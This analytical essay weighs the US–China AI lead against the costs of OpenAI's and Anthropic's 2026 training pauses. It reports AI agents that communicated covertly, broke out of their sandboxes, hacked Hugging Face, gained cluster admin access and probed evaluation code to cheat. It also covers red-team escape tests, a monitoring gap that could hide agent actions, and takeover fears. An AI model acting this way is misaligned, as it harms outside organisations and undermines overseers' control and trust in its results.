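Other estimates range from almost nothing to a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". A common figure for open-weight models in general is about four months. On the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, two Chinese models trailed by four to seven months, and in October Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China,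 says American systems are "at least several months" ahead. Amodei gave the highest figure in November, writing that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). That is an upper limit on the usual lead, not his estimate of the average.

Some of this disagreement comes from the tests. On a benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered, a large difference in capability looks small, as in the invented example above. Epoch also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks. If so, its index understates how far behind those models are. A model can also be close to the frontier in mathematics but further behind in hacking.

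These figures leave out both countries' unreleased models, so they may also misrepresent how capable a developer's best models are. A company that uses a strong model internally for months before releasing it has a longer lead than its public scores show. Anthropic says Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary, but testers can still measure those models if the public can use them.

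### What shortens a lag

Followers don't have to repeat all of the leader's work. In 2017, Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give this as one of several examples of how quickly knowledge spreads. A leader can also help its rivals just by succeeding. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said little about how it had trained the model to reason, but competitors now knew that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

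Developers can also copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. This is much cheaper than making the same discoveries themselves. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stealing a model's weights would shorten the lag even further, because the thief would have the model itself. Arbel and Tokson know of at least one breach at a major AI company in which intruders stole proprietary data, though they do not say that the data included weights.

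### What lengthens it

Chips are the main obstacle for Chinese developers. US export controls restrict the sale to China of the most advanced American AI chips and some of the machines that make them. Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output will be 4% of Nvidia's, measured by total computing power, falling to 2% in 2027. It also cites a study which found that with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. This gap in computing power is far larger than the gap between the two countries' models suggests, so Anthropic thinks China has stayed close by other means.

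Chinese companies can get restricted chips through smuggling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. Chinese companies can also rent the chips abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia, a practice the export controls do not cover because they apply to chip sales, not remote use.

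Recursive self-improvement could widen the gap, since the country with more chips could put more AI systems to work on research. Anthropic expects this and says that closing the loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last, because more computing power brings diminishing returns in model quality and electricity may eventually matter more than chips. They say China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. Nobody has yet seen fully automated AI research, so neither side has direct evidence.

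### Whether a pause would let China overtake

How much of their lead American developers would lose by pausing also depends on how Chinese developers make progress. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind and all American developers stop for three months.

If the Chinese developers do their own research at the American pace, they end the three-month pause four months behind and stay there. If they can only copy what American companies released seven months earlier, they also close to four months at first, but the lag grows back to seven once they reach the three months in which the Americans made no progress. A ten-month pause would put the independent researchers three months ahead, while the copiers would only draw level and wait.

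Real developers both build on rivals' work and do their own research. R1 drew on OpenAI's discovery, but DeepSeek also did research of its own, and Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 moved the contest from chips to algorithms, where Chinese developers are stronger. Still, anyone who says that China depends on copying American models, as Anthropic's paper does at length, should also expect China to slow down somewhat if America does. If China does depend on copying, an American slowdown is less risky than it looks.

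### The case for staying ahead of China

American officials of both parties warn against falling behind. Vice President JD Vance fears that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz wants to outrace China "in innovation", without European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, says that a country behind in AI will fall behind economically, militarily and scientifically. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, goes furthest by arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

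Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest. Those people can refuse, but AI could do the work in their place. The Chinese government already uses facial recognition and other surveillance in Xinjiang, and Anthropic expects better models to make such repression cheaper and more thorough. It also argues that the same models could help China's armed forces, for instance by finding weaknesses in American computer systems.

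Even a few months' lead could matter in cybersecurity. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before any comparable Chinese model existed. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed such bugs.

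Anthropic also offers evidence that Chinese developers are less careful, whereas OpenAI's lawyers offered none about the rivals they named in 2025. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers also release many of their models with open weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

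This is fairly good evidence about misuse but much weaker about loss of control. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still pursue goals of its own, and American developers have had serious accidents in which agents escaped their tests. An American lead could reduce the risk from criminals and authoritarian governments without reducing the risk that an AI system escapes human control.

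Anthropic also argues that a close race would itself make AI less safe. With Chinese models just behind, companies would feel pressure to release theirs sooner, and governments would hesitate to regulate. A long American lead would give both time to be careful. As in the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, this works only if the leader uses its lead to take precautions, but officials like Hegseth want to use it to go faster.

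Most of this case supports export controls rather than faster development. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. If so, the American government can protect the lead by controlling chips, which gives developers more room to slow down. Amodei wants both to slow frontier development and to keep the export controls.

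A single company also can't use the national argument to defend its own lead. If Anthropic paused for two months, OpenAI and Google would probably still be ahead of every Chinese developer. The argument applies to a rule that slows all the leading American companies, or to one company's pause only if that pause somehow slows the others too.

### Is there a race to win?

Arbel and Tokson think the idea of an AI race is mistaken because AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race. A country could turn a temporary lead into permanent victory only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. They call such an unprovoked attack a moral abomination and doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to any network.

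They also argue that talk of a race helps create one. When one country invests more for its own protection, the other sees a threat and does the same, and each then points to the other's spending as proof that it was right.

Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line and prefers to speak of a continuing contest. The disagreement is about how much a temporary lead is worth. Arbel and Tokson say the rewards are minimal, but that seems to understate them for cybersecurity, where months of early access let defenders repair their software before attackers have an equally good model. They are more convincing when they say that a lead is one benefit among several and that governments should weigh it against the risks of being less careful, as they do for medicines and cars.

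### What safety rules would cost

The writer Scott Alexander guessed on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that outside safety audits and a way to verify where chips are would add "maybe another 1%" to the burden of the modest safety bills then under debate. If those bills also impose a 1% burden, and a 2% burden slows American progress by 2%, the United States would lose about a week each year. That is small compared with a lag of six months or so, and hardly a reason to avoid the rules. Even a 10% burden would delay progress by only about five weeks a year.

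Some of Alexander's readers thought 1% was far too low. One wrote that verifying the location of chips would mean re-engineering how companies sell chips and run data centres. Another pointed out that a cap on computing power for training would cost more every year, as developers acquired more chips they were not allowed to use. These are fair objections. Alexander's figure is a guess about light rules and does not include the cost of a real slowdown.

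He also noticed that some people who oppose safety rules because of China support selling Nvidia's chips there. Anyone who thinks a few audits would endanger the American lead should worry much more about selling China chips, which are what it lacks most.

### What people in China say

Executives at leading Chinese companies say they lack chips and may fall further behind, while Chinese officials and state media say export controls are futile. Anthropic believes the executives and suspects the officials of trying to influence American policy. Anthropic's reading is plausible, though the executives may have their own reasons to complain about a shortage.

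Alexander writes that people in China are having the same argument, over whether China can put safety first without losing to America. He also thinks the Chinese "don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence". If he is right, China is not racing to build what Americans most fear it will build first, and it might not hurry to overtake them during a pause. But beliefs can change quickly once a rival shows that something works, as OpenAI did with o1. One commenter on the blog says the Chinese government might promote sincere safety researchers to win one-sided concessions. American officials therefore have good reason to look for evidence of what Chinese developers are doing, such as how they use chips, and not to rely only on what people say.

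### A lead that invites attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even a successful race might not make the winner safe. If a state is about to build superintelligence, its rivals have reason to stop it, because it may be able to dominate every other state if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may die if it doesn't. They could hack its training runs or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres.

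Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading powers. If they are right, the one- or two-year lead that Anthropic hopes for could be a dangerous time, because China would then have the most to fear and the least to lose. Facilitators of the Intelligence Rising games similarly saw trailing teams attack the leader.

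They also oppose a voluntary pause, because they expect armed forces to want the abilities that would trigger it and each side to suspect the other of continuing in secret. They don't favour leaving developers unrestricted either, or building superintelligence in a single government project, which satellites could easily find. They recommend deterrence together with strict controls on chips and more chip manufacturing at home.

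Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in an AI race would accept a risk above 10% to avoid losing to a rival. They also think that, with today's safeguards, fully automated AI research at full speed would probably end in a loss of control. If they are right about that, winning the race offers little protection, no matter who the rival is.

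Deterrence needs a line that both sides can recognise, which is hard to draw when commercial developers improve their models a little at a time. A rival that mistook an ordinary training run for a breach could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list the choice of that line as an unsolved problem.

### The missile gap

Americans have been wrong about a rival's lead before. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and many Americans concluded that it was also ahead in long-range missiles. A National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 projected that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

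New satellite photographs showed otherwise. In September 1961, another National Intelligence Estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, and the true figure was probably about four. By then the United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles and about 80 missiles on submarines. It had been ahead while its politicians argued about how to catch up, and it later built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

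The early forecasts described what Soviet factories could produce, and people mistook this for what they were producing. Many also had an interest in believing the high figures. The US Air Force wanted more missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, liked to boast about his. President Eisenhower had spy plane photographs that cast doubt on the gap, but he could not publish them without revealing the flights. An AI developer or a government that warns about secret Chinese progress may likewise want money or freedom from regulation, and may be unable to show its best evidence. It should at least say whether it knows what China is building or only what China could build.

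The comparison with missiles fails in other ways. Almost nobody claims that China is ahead in AI, only that it is close and could overtake, and anyone with access to a released model can test it. A country can also copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, which it couldn't do with a missile, so an American lead in AI may disappear faster than the lead in missiles did. And a government that cannot see a rival's unreleased models may overestimate or underestimate the threat they pose.

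## The pauses and staff transfers of 2026 and what they cost

When developers are only weeks apart, a company that stops work for two or six weeks can be expected to lose its place. Several companies paused in 2026, but their pauses are an imperfect test of that prediction because most followed accidents, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at about the same time, and some of the delayed models have not been released yet.

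### The model Anthropic held back

The longest delay of the year was to a release, not a training run. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the general public from February to June because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about the company, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

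Epoch's scores are compatible with that. In June, Claude Fable 5 was only about a week of progress behind OpenAI's best model. If Anthropic really was several months ahead in February, almost none of that lead remained by the time the public could use its new models. This partly supports the leadership claim, since caution used up a lead. But Anthropic was still level with OpenAI after the delay, which also gave organisations with early access, such as the makers of Firefox, time to fix their software before the release. A company that holds back a release can also still use the model in its own research, so it loses customers more than progress.

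### How the Hugging Face incident led to a pause

OpenAI's pauses began with an accident. In May and June 2026, it started training several research models that it did not plan to release, using reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Many of the AI agents running on these models were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these agents found that they could leave files for one another on an internal server that stored software packages, and could use the server to fetch things from the internet.

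An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it by 8 July and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know that the agents had been using the server as a message board.

The agents had a new message board the same day. Many of them were stuck on ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved, and they started looking for answers on other companies' computers. They began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and by then the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

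The findings suggest why OpenAI stopped some training as well as the tests. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the network and the evaluation code for ways to cheat. The training reinforced this behavior, so more of it could have made the problem worse. OpenAI might not have noticed, because its monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

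This episode counts against hurrying. OpenAI had stopped its cybersecurity evaluations for a few days in early July and resumed them before it understood what the agents had done. A longer halt might have delayed its work by another week or two. The attack interrupted that work for longer, forced OpenAI to rebuild a research system and led California to sue it in November. OpenAI might have found nothing during a longer halt, but somebody there had already seen part of the problem. Estimates of the harm a pause does to a developer should subtract the harm from accidents it might prevent.

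### OpenAI's August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. On 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

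OpenAI had already committed to halting development in that situation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reprints a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders reminded the company of its 2025 statement that it would "halt further development" at the critical level until it had strong safeguards. OpenAI's own framework and a widely known attack left it few respectable alternatives to slowing down, so the slowdown was not purely a public-spirited choice.

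On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It gave no start or end date. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it tested safeguards and the models' behaviour on a smaller scale. Many other Astra workloads also remained paused until OpenAI could move them to safer environments, starting with safety and alignment work. Some Astra training continued because it already met the new standard.

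OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI's rivals did not publicly join its pause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause, and PYMNTS titled an article *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Still, the frontier was unusually quiet. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, though the developers had no formal agreement. Siegler added that cynics would say the companies wanted to shut out competitors, control their spending before selling shares to the public, or cope with a shortage of computing power. Any of these could have been a motive alongside safety,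 and each would have made pausing less of a sacrifice.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause was broader than the August one. It covered RL training and internal use of the company's frontier models and lasted until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

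During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and said its monitors would probably have caught an easy escape. But on 22 October, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI ended the pause on its own judgment, which is a weaker standard than outside verification.

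OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that by 26 November OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. The next release therefore came at most two months after the report.

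Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and a month later the model shared first place with Astra on Epoch's index. Anthropic must have finished nearly all the work on Opus 5.5 before OpenAI stopped, so the model's ranking doesn't show that a rival gained from OpenAI's caution.

### Anthropic's pauses and its delayed training run

Anthropic had accidents too, and disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. On 31 August, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations with outside partners and had paused for several weeks its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. This narrower pause allowed other training to continue. It probably overlapped with the days in August when Anthropic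 reportedly saw no need to pause, so that report is best read as referring to training in general.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's repairs included cutting off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and building a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is different because, he said, no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. If it isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer. Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another during testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

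Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and smaller research projects continued. Amodei expects this research to make up for some of the delay but by no means all, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research recurs with each new model. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out 48 days apart. If new frontier models kept arriving at that rate, capability researchers would be without the latest one for about two weeks in every seven. They could still use the previous model, so they would lose only the extra help the new one provides, which is small when models improve gradually and large when one is much better than the last. Safety work is exempt, but Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability,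 and that Amodei did not say anyone would check whether staff observed the wait.

The same critic asks how outsiders could know that the pretraining delay happened, since they never saw the original November date. There is some evidence that it did. Anthropic disclosed on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something.

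### People and computing power

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, as Fortune reported in September. By the end of November, dozens of other technical staff had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, some of them senior technical leaders. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the dozens came mainly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams. (Inference means running a finished model.)

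The effect of a staff transfer depends as much on which teams people leave as on how many people move. Moving a product engineer to security slows work on an app, while moving a pretraining researcher slows work on the next model. The November transfers are of the second kind, and they may delay Anthropic by more than the six weeks if people do not return when pretraining begins. Anthropic has used the extra effort to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues, build closed-off clusters for its most sensitive models, and start replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. Before adopting a major improvement to its training methods, it also assesses whether the change is safe and leaves the model easy to monitor.

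Greg Brockman said OpenAI temporarily paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. His figure refers to projects, so the share of engineers who moved may have been different.

OpenAI also shifted computing power. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had moved resources towards safety. In its announcement, OpenAI gave no total but estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the inference it monitors. The effect on the whole company depends on how much inference is monitored. If monitored inference used a third of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add about 7% to the total. Unlike a temporary pause, monitoring requires extra computing power for as long as it continues, and the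 amount grows as the models are used more.

### What a delay costs in capability

The top score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year. This rate gives a rough estimate of how far each delay set the developer back, assuming the developer made no progress during the delay and would otherwise have kept up with the frontier.

| Delay | Length | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 |
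| OpenAI's August pause in RL | 2 weeks | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | at least 6 weeks | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos | about 4 months | 4.7 to 5 |

These figures are probably too high for the training pauses, because research never stopped completely. For Mythos, the figure measures how far rivals could advance before the public got the model, not how much progress Anthropic lost.

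AI's help with research could make the figures too low. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that the company's AI was improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the index sped up by the same factors, it would rise a little over 3 points in six weeks, with a range of 2 to 5. This applies METR's result more broadly than was intended. The estimate concerns one kind of task at one company, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the recent pace of the index may already include part of the speed-up. But it explains why a developer might now consider six weeks a large loss.

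Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The top models were two points apart in September and level in October, so a loss of 1.7 points could be enough to lose first place. Outsiders could not confidently detect a loss that small, since Epoch's margin of error for a single model has been as wide as 12 points. Chinese models trail by six or seven months on the same index, so a six-week delay would use up between a fifth and a quarter of that lead.

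### Whether anyone lost their place

OpenAI took first place on Epoch's index with Astra less than a week after restarting its largest run. OpenAI must have done most of Astra's training before the August pause, and without the pause the model might have come out two weeks earlier or a little stronger. But the two weeks set OpenAI back by at most about half a point on the index, and Astra led by two points. This is a clear case of a leading developer stopping some of its most important training and still coming out ahead.

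Google had the best November. It had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Early users were enthusiastic about Neon, and Google says it ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, which would put it ahead of Anthropic's best model there. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it took first place on the same firm's general index.

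Anthropic's pretraining delay cannot have caused Google to overtake it with Neon, because a model that Anthropic began pretraining in November would not have been ready by the 18th. Anthropic's earlier steps could have contributed a little; for example, the environments it paused in the summer might have improved Fable 5.2. But ordinary competition is enough to explain the result, since first place had been changing hands every few weeks before anyone paused.

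Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, disputed the idea that a company that stops merely loses its place to others. He argued in August that developers were not in a prisoner's dilemma. In his view, the situation was very dangerous, and one person or company stopping made it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced that stopping alone was rational, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks before. The events of 2026 fit Irving's view only loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut back in the summer, but both had just had similar accidents, which explain the cutbacks better than imitation does. Google and OpenAI kept releasing models after Anthropic disclosed its delay in October, but they had probably trained those models already, so the releases are weak evidence of how either company responded.

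### Revenue, customers and shareholders

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for either. In September, Altman acknowledged that precautions slow a company down and said they were worth it. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", The Free Press Journal reported in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. His statement directly counters the use of the leadership claim as a general excuse. By then OpenAI was also taking time before each major RL run to write an explicit argument for why the run would be safe.

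On 30 November, Altman and Brockman returned to the problem of rivals in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They praised competition because it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also wanted common safety standards because, according to UA.News's summary, a careful company would otherwise lose out to competitors that ignored the risks.

Anthropic makes the larger claim about its own sacrifices. Amodei writes that it has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz only partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that means a near-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. The hold on Mythos is Anthropic's best example. The pretraining delay may become another, but nobody can yet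 say what Anthropic gave up.

The commercial evidence shows no obvious damage. Axios reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, compared with more than $40 billion in reports from mid-August. The newer figure comes from unnamed sources, and recurring revenue projects current sales over a year, so a popular launch can raise it quickly. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that eight days after Astra's launch, demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing power for existing ones.

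Customers pay for models that already exist, so a training pause would barely affect sales until the next model was late. A company that cannot serve everyone who wants to subscribe might even benefit in the short run, if it can use the idle chips for customers. Withholding a finished model has a more immediate cost, but OpenAI's revenue figures don't show what GPT-6.1 would have earned.

Anthropic's share sale is better evidence of how a delay affects fundraising. In its prospectus, the company told investors about the pretraining delay and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. Investors who had read the prospectus bought shares despite the delay. That counts against the fear that a developer must promise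 to move as fast as possible to raise money, at least when the delay is short and the company is close to the lead.

The share price also rose by about 7% on 30 November, the morning the delay made headlines, but this proves much less. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Attentive investors also already knew about the delay. A fall in the price after a much longer delay would be more informative.

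### Before the delayed models appear

Anthropic will start pretraining its next model in January at the earliest and will then need to train it further and test it. Until the model comes out, the effect of the six-week delay can only be estimated, and even the model's rank at release won't settle the question. If it comes out two points behind a rival's, the delay could be the reason, but so could the transfer of pretraining staff to security work or a discovery at the rival company. If it comes out ahead, Anthropic might have had a larger lead without the delay. The effect of OpenAI's delayed run is also hard to judge, because outsiders cannot tell whether the run contributed to Astra 6.2 or to a model still to come.

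Measurements inside the companies would be more useful. METR has already estimated how fast Anthropic's AI was improving between August and October, before most of the later transfers. If METR repeated the estimate in the spring, it could see whether progress slowed after the transfers and recovered once pretraining began. It would also need a similar estimate for at least one competitor to separate the effect of Anthropic's choices from an industry-wide change.

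The benefits will be harder to measure than the delay to a model's release, because a theft or an escape that Anthropic prevented leaves no trace. The best available evidence would be outside testers failing to break into the new clusters with attacks that would have worked before. Without such tests, a company could spend six weeks on security, come out a point or two behind, and be unable to show the public what it gained.

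## Asking all developers to slow down together

If no developer can slow down alone without losing ground to rivals, a slowdown has to bind all of them. Anthropic drew this conclusion in June 2026, when it suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development. According to Scientific American, the company gave few details. It pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, and said the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine.

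Four months earlier, Anthropic had used the same premise about rivals to justify withdrawing its promise to pause. The specificity of a call for common limits therefore matters, because a vague one lets a developer carry on as before.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier" in July. They asked for a framework that could slow development, but not for a slowdown itself. The petition is stronger evidence than an executive's statement because many of the signatories see unreleased models and know how their employers behave under pressure. But they can testify only to that pressure, not to how any rival would respond if it eased.

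Amodei borrowed the letter's title for his September essay and gave two reasons for acting then. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved, he wrote, like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not show how he arrived at this timeframe.

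Some evidence supports the first reason. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a test in which Anthropic's models proposed and tried out ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't show when AI will be able to do all the research.

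By "pacing", Amodei means that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders confirm this. He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
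3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all expressed support. Altman also promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. But the first step alone doesn't slow anyone down. The second step would answer the leadership claim, though in September Amodei had not yet said what the limits should be.

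### What the White House accord binds anyone to

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

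The accord sets no limit on speed, so its value is as a foundation for later steps. An outside auditor could become an embedded evaluator, and Amodei credits the accord with advocating steps similar to his first. Altman has argued that the accord's promise to develop safety standards gives the companies a reason to discuss a common measure of capability. Meta and xAI also signed the accord, which gives it an advantage over Anthropic's and OpenAI's own promises.

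### A law with five principles

On 30 November, Amodei turned his second step into an outline for American legislation. Common Dreams judged it more detailed than anything OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI had proposed. It has five parts:

- Developers assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine it, and the government can block a model that it considers unsafe.
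- Embedded evaluators work inside each company.
- A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.
- Developers must meet safety thresholds before they advance capabilities further.

The waiting period is the most concrete limit on speed. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and would let a qualified agency extend it. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build a successor once it has a new model to help. A 60-day wait would make the cycle a third longer. If AI cut the building time to 20 days, the same wait would make the cycle four times as long. However short the building time became, a developer could complete only about six cycles a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is slow and the most effect in the runaway case that Amodei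 fears.

However, the waiting rule limits the number of steps, not their size. Staff could also keep working with the previous model during the wait. Somebody would have to decide which models are strong enough to trigger it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out 48 days apart. If every such release counted, a 60-day wait would mean that capability researchers never had the newest model, and a 90-day wait would leave them two models behind for 42 days out of every 48. If only exceptional models counted, the rule might seldom apply. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days, though the company says this could grow over time.

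Under Amodei's outline, public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei also wants any federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the federal law.

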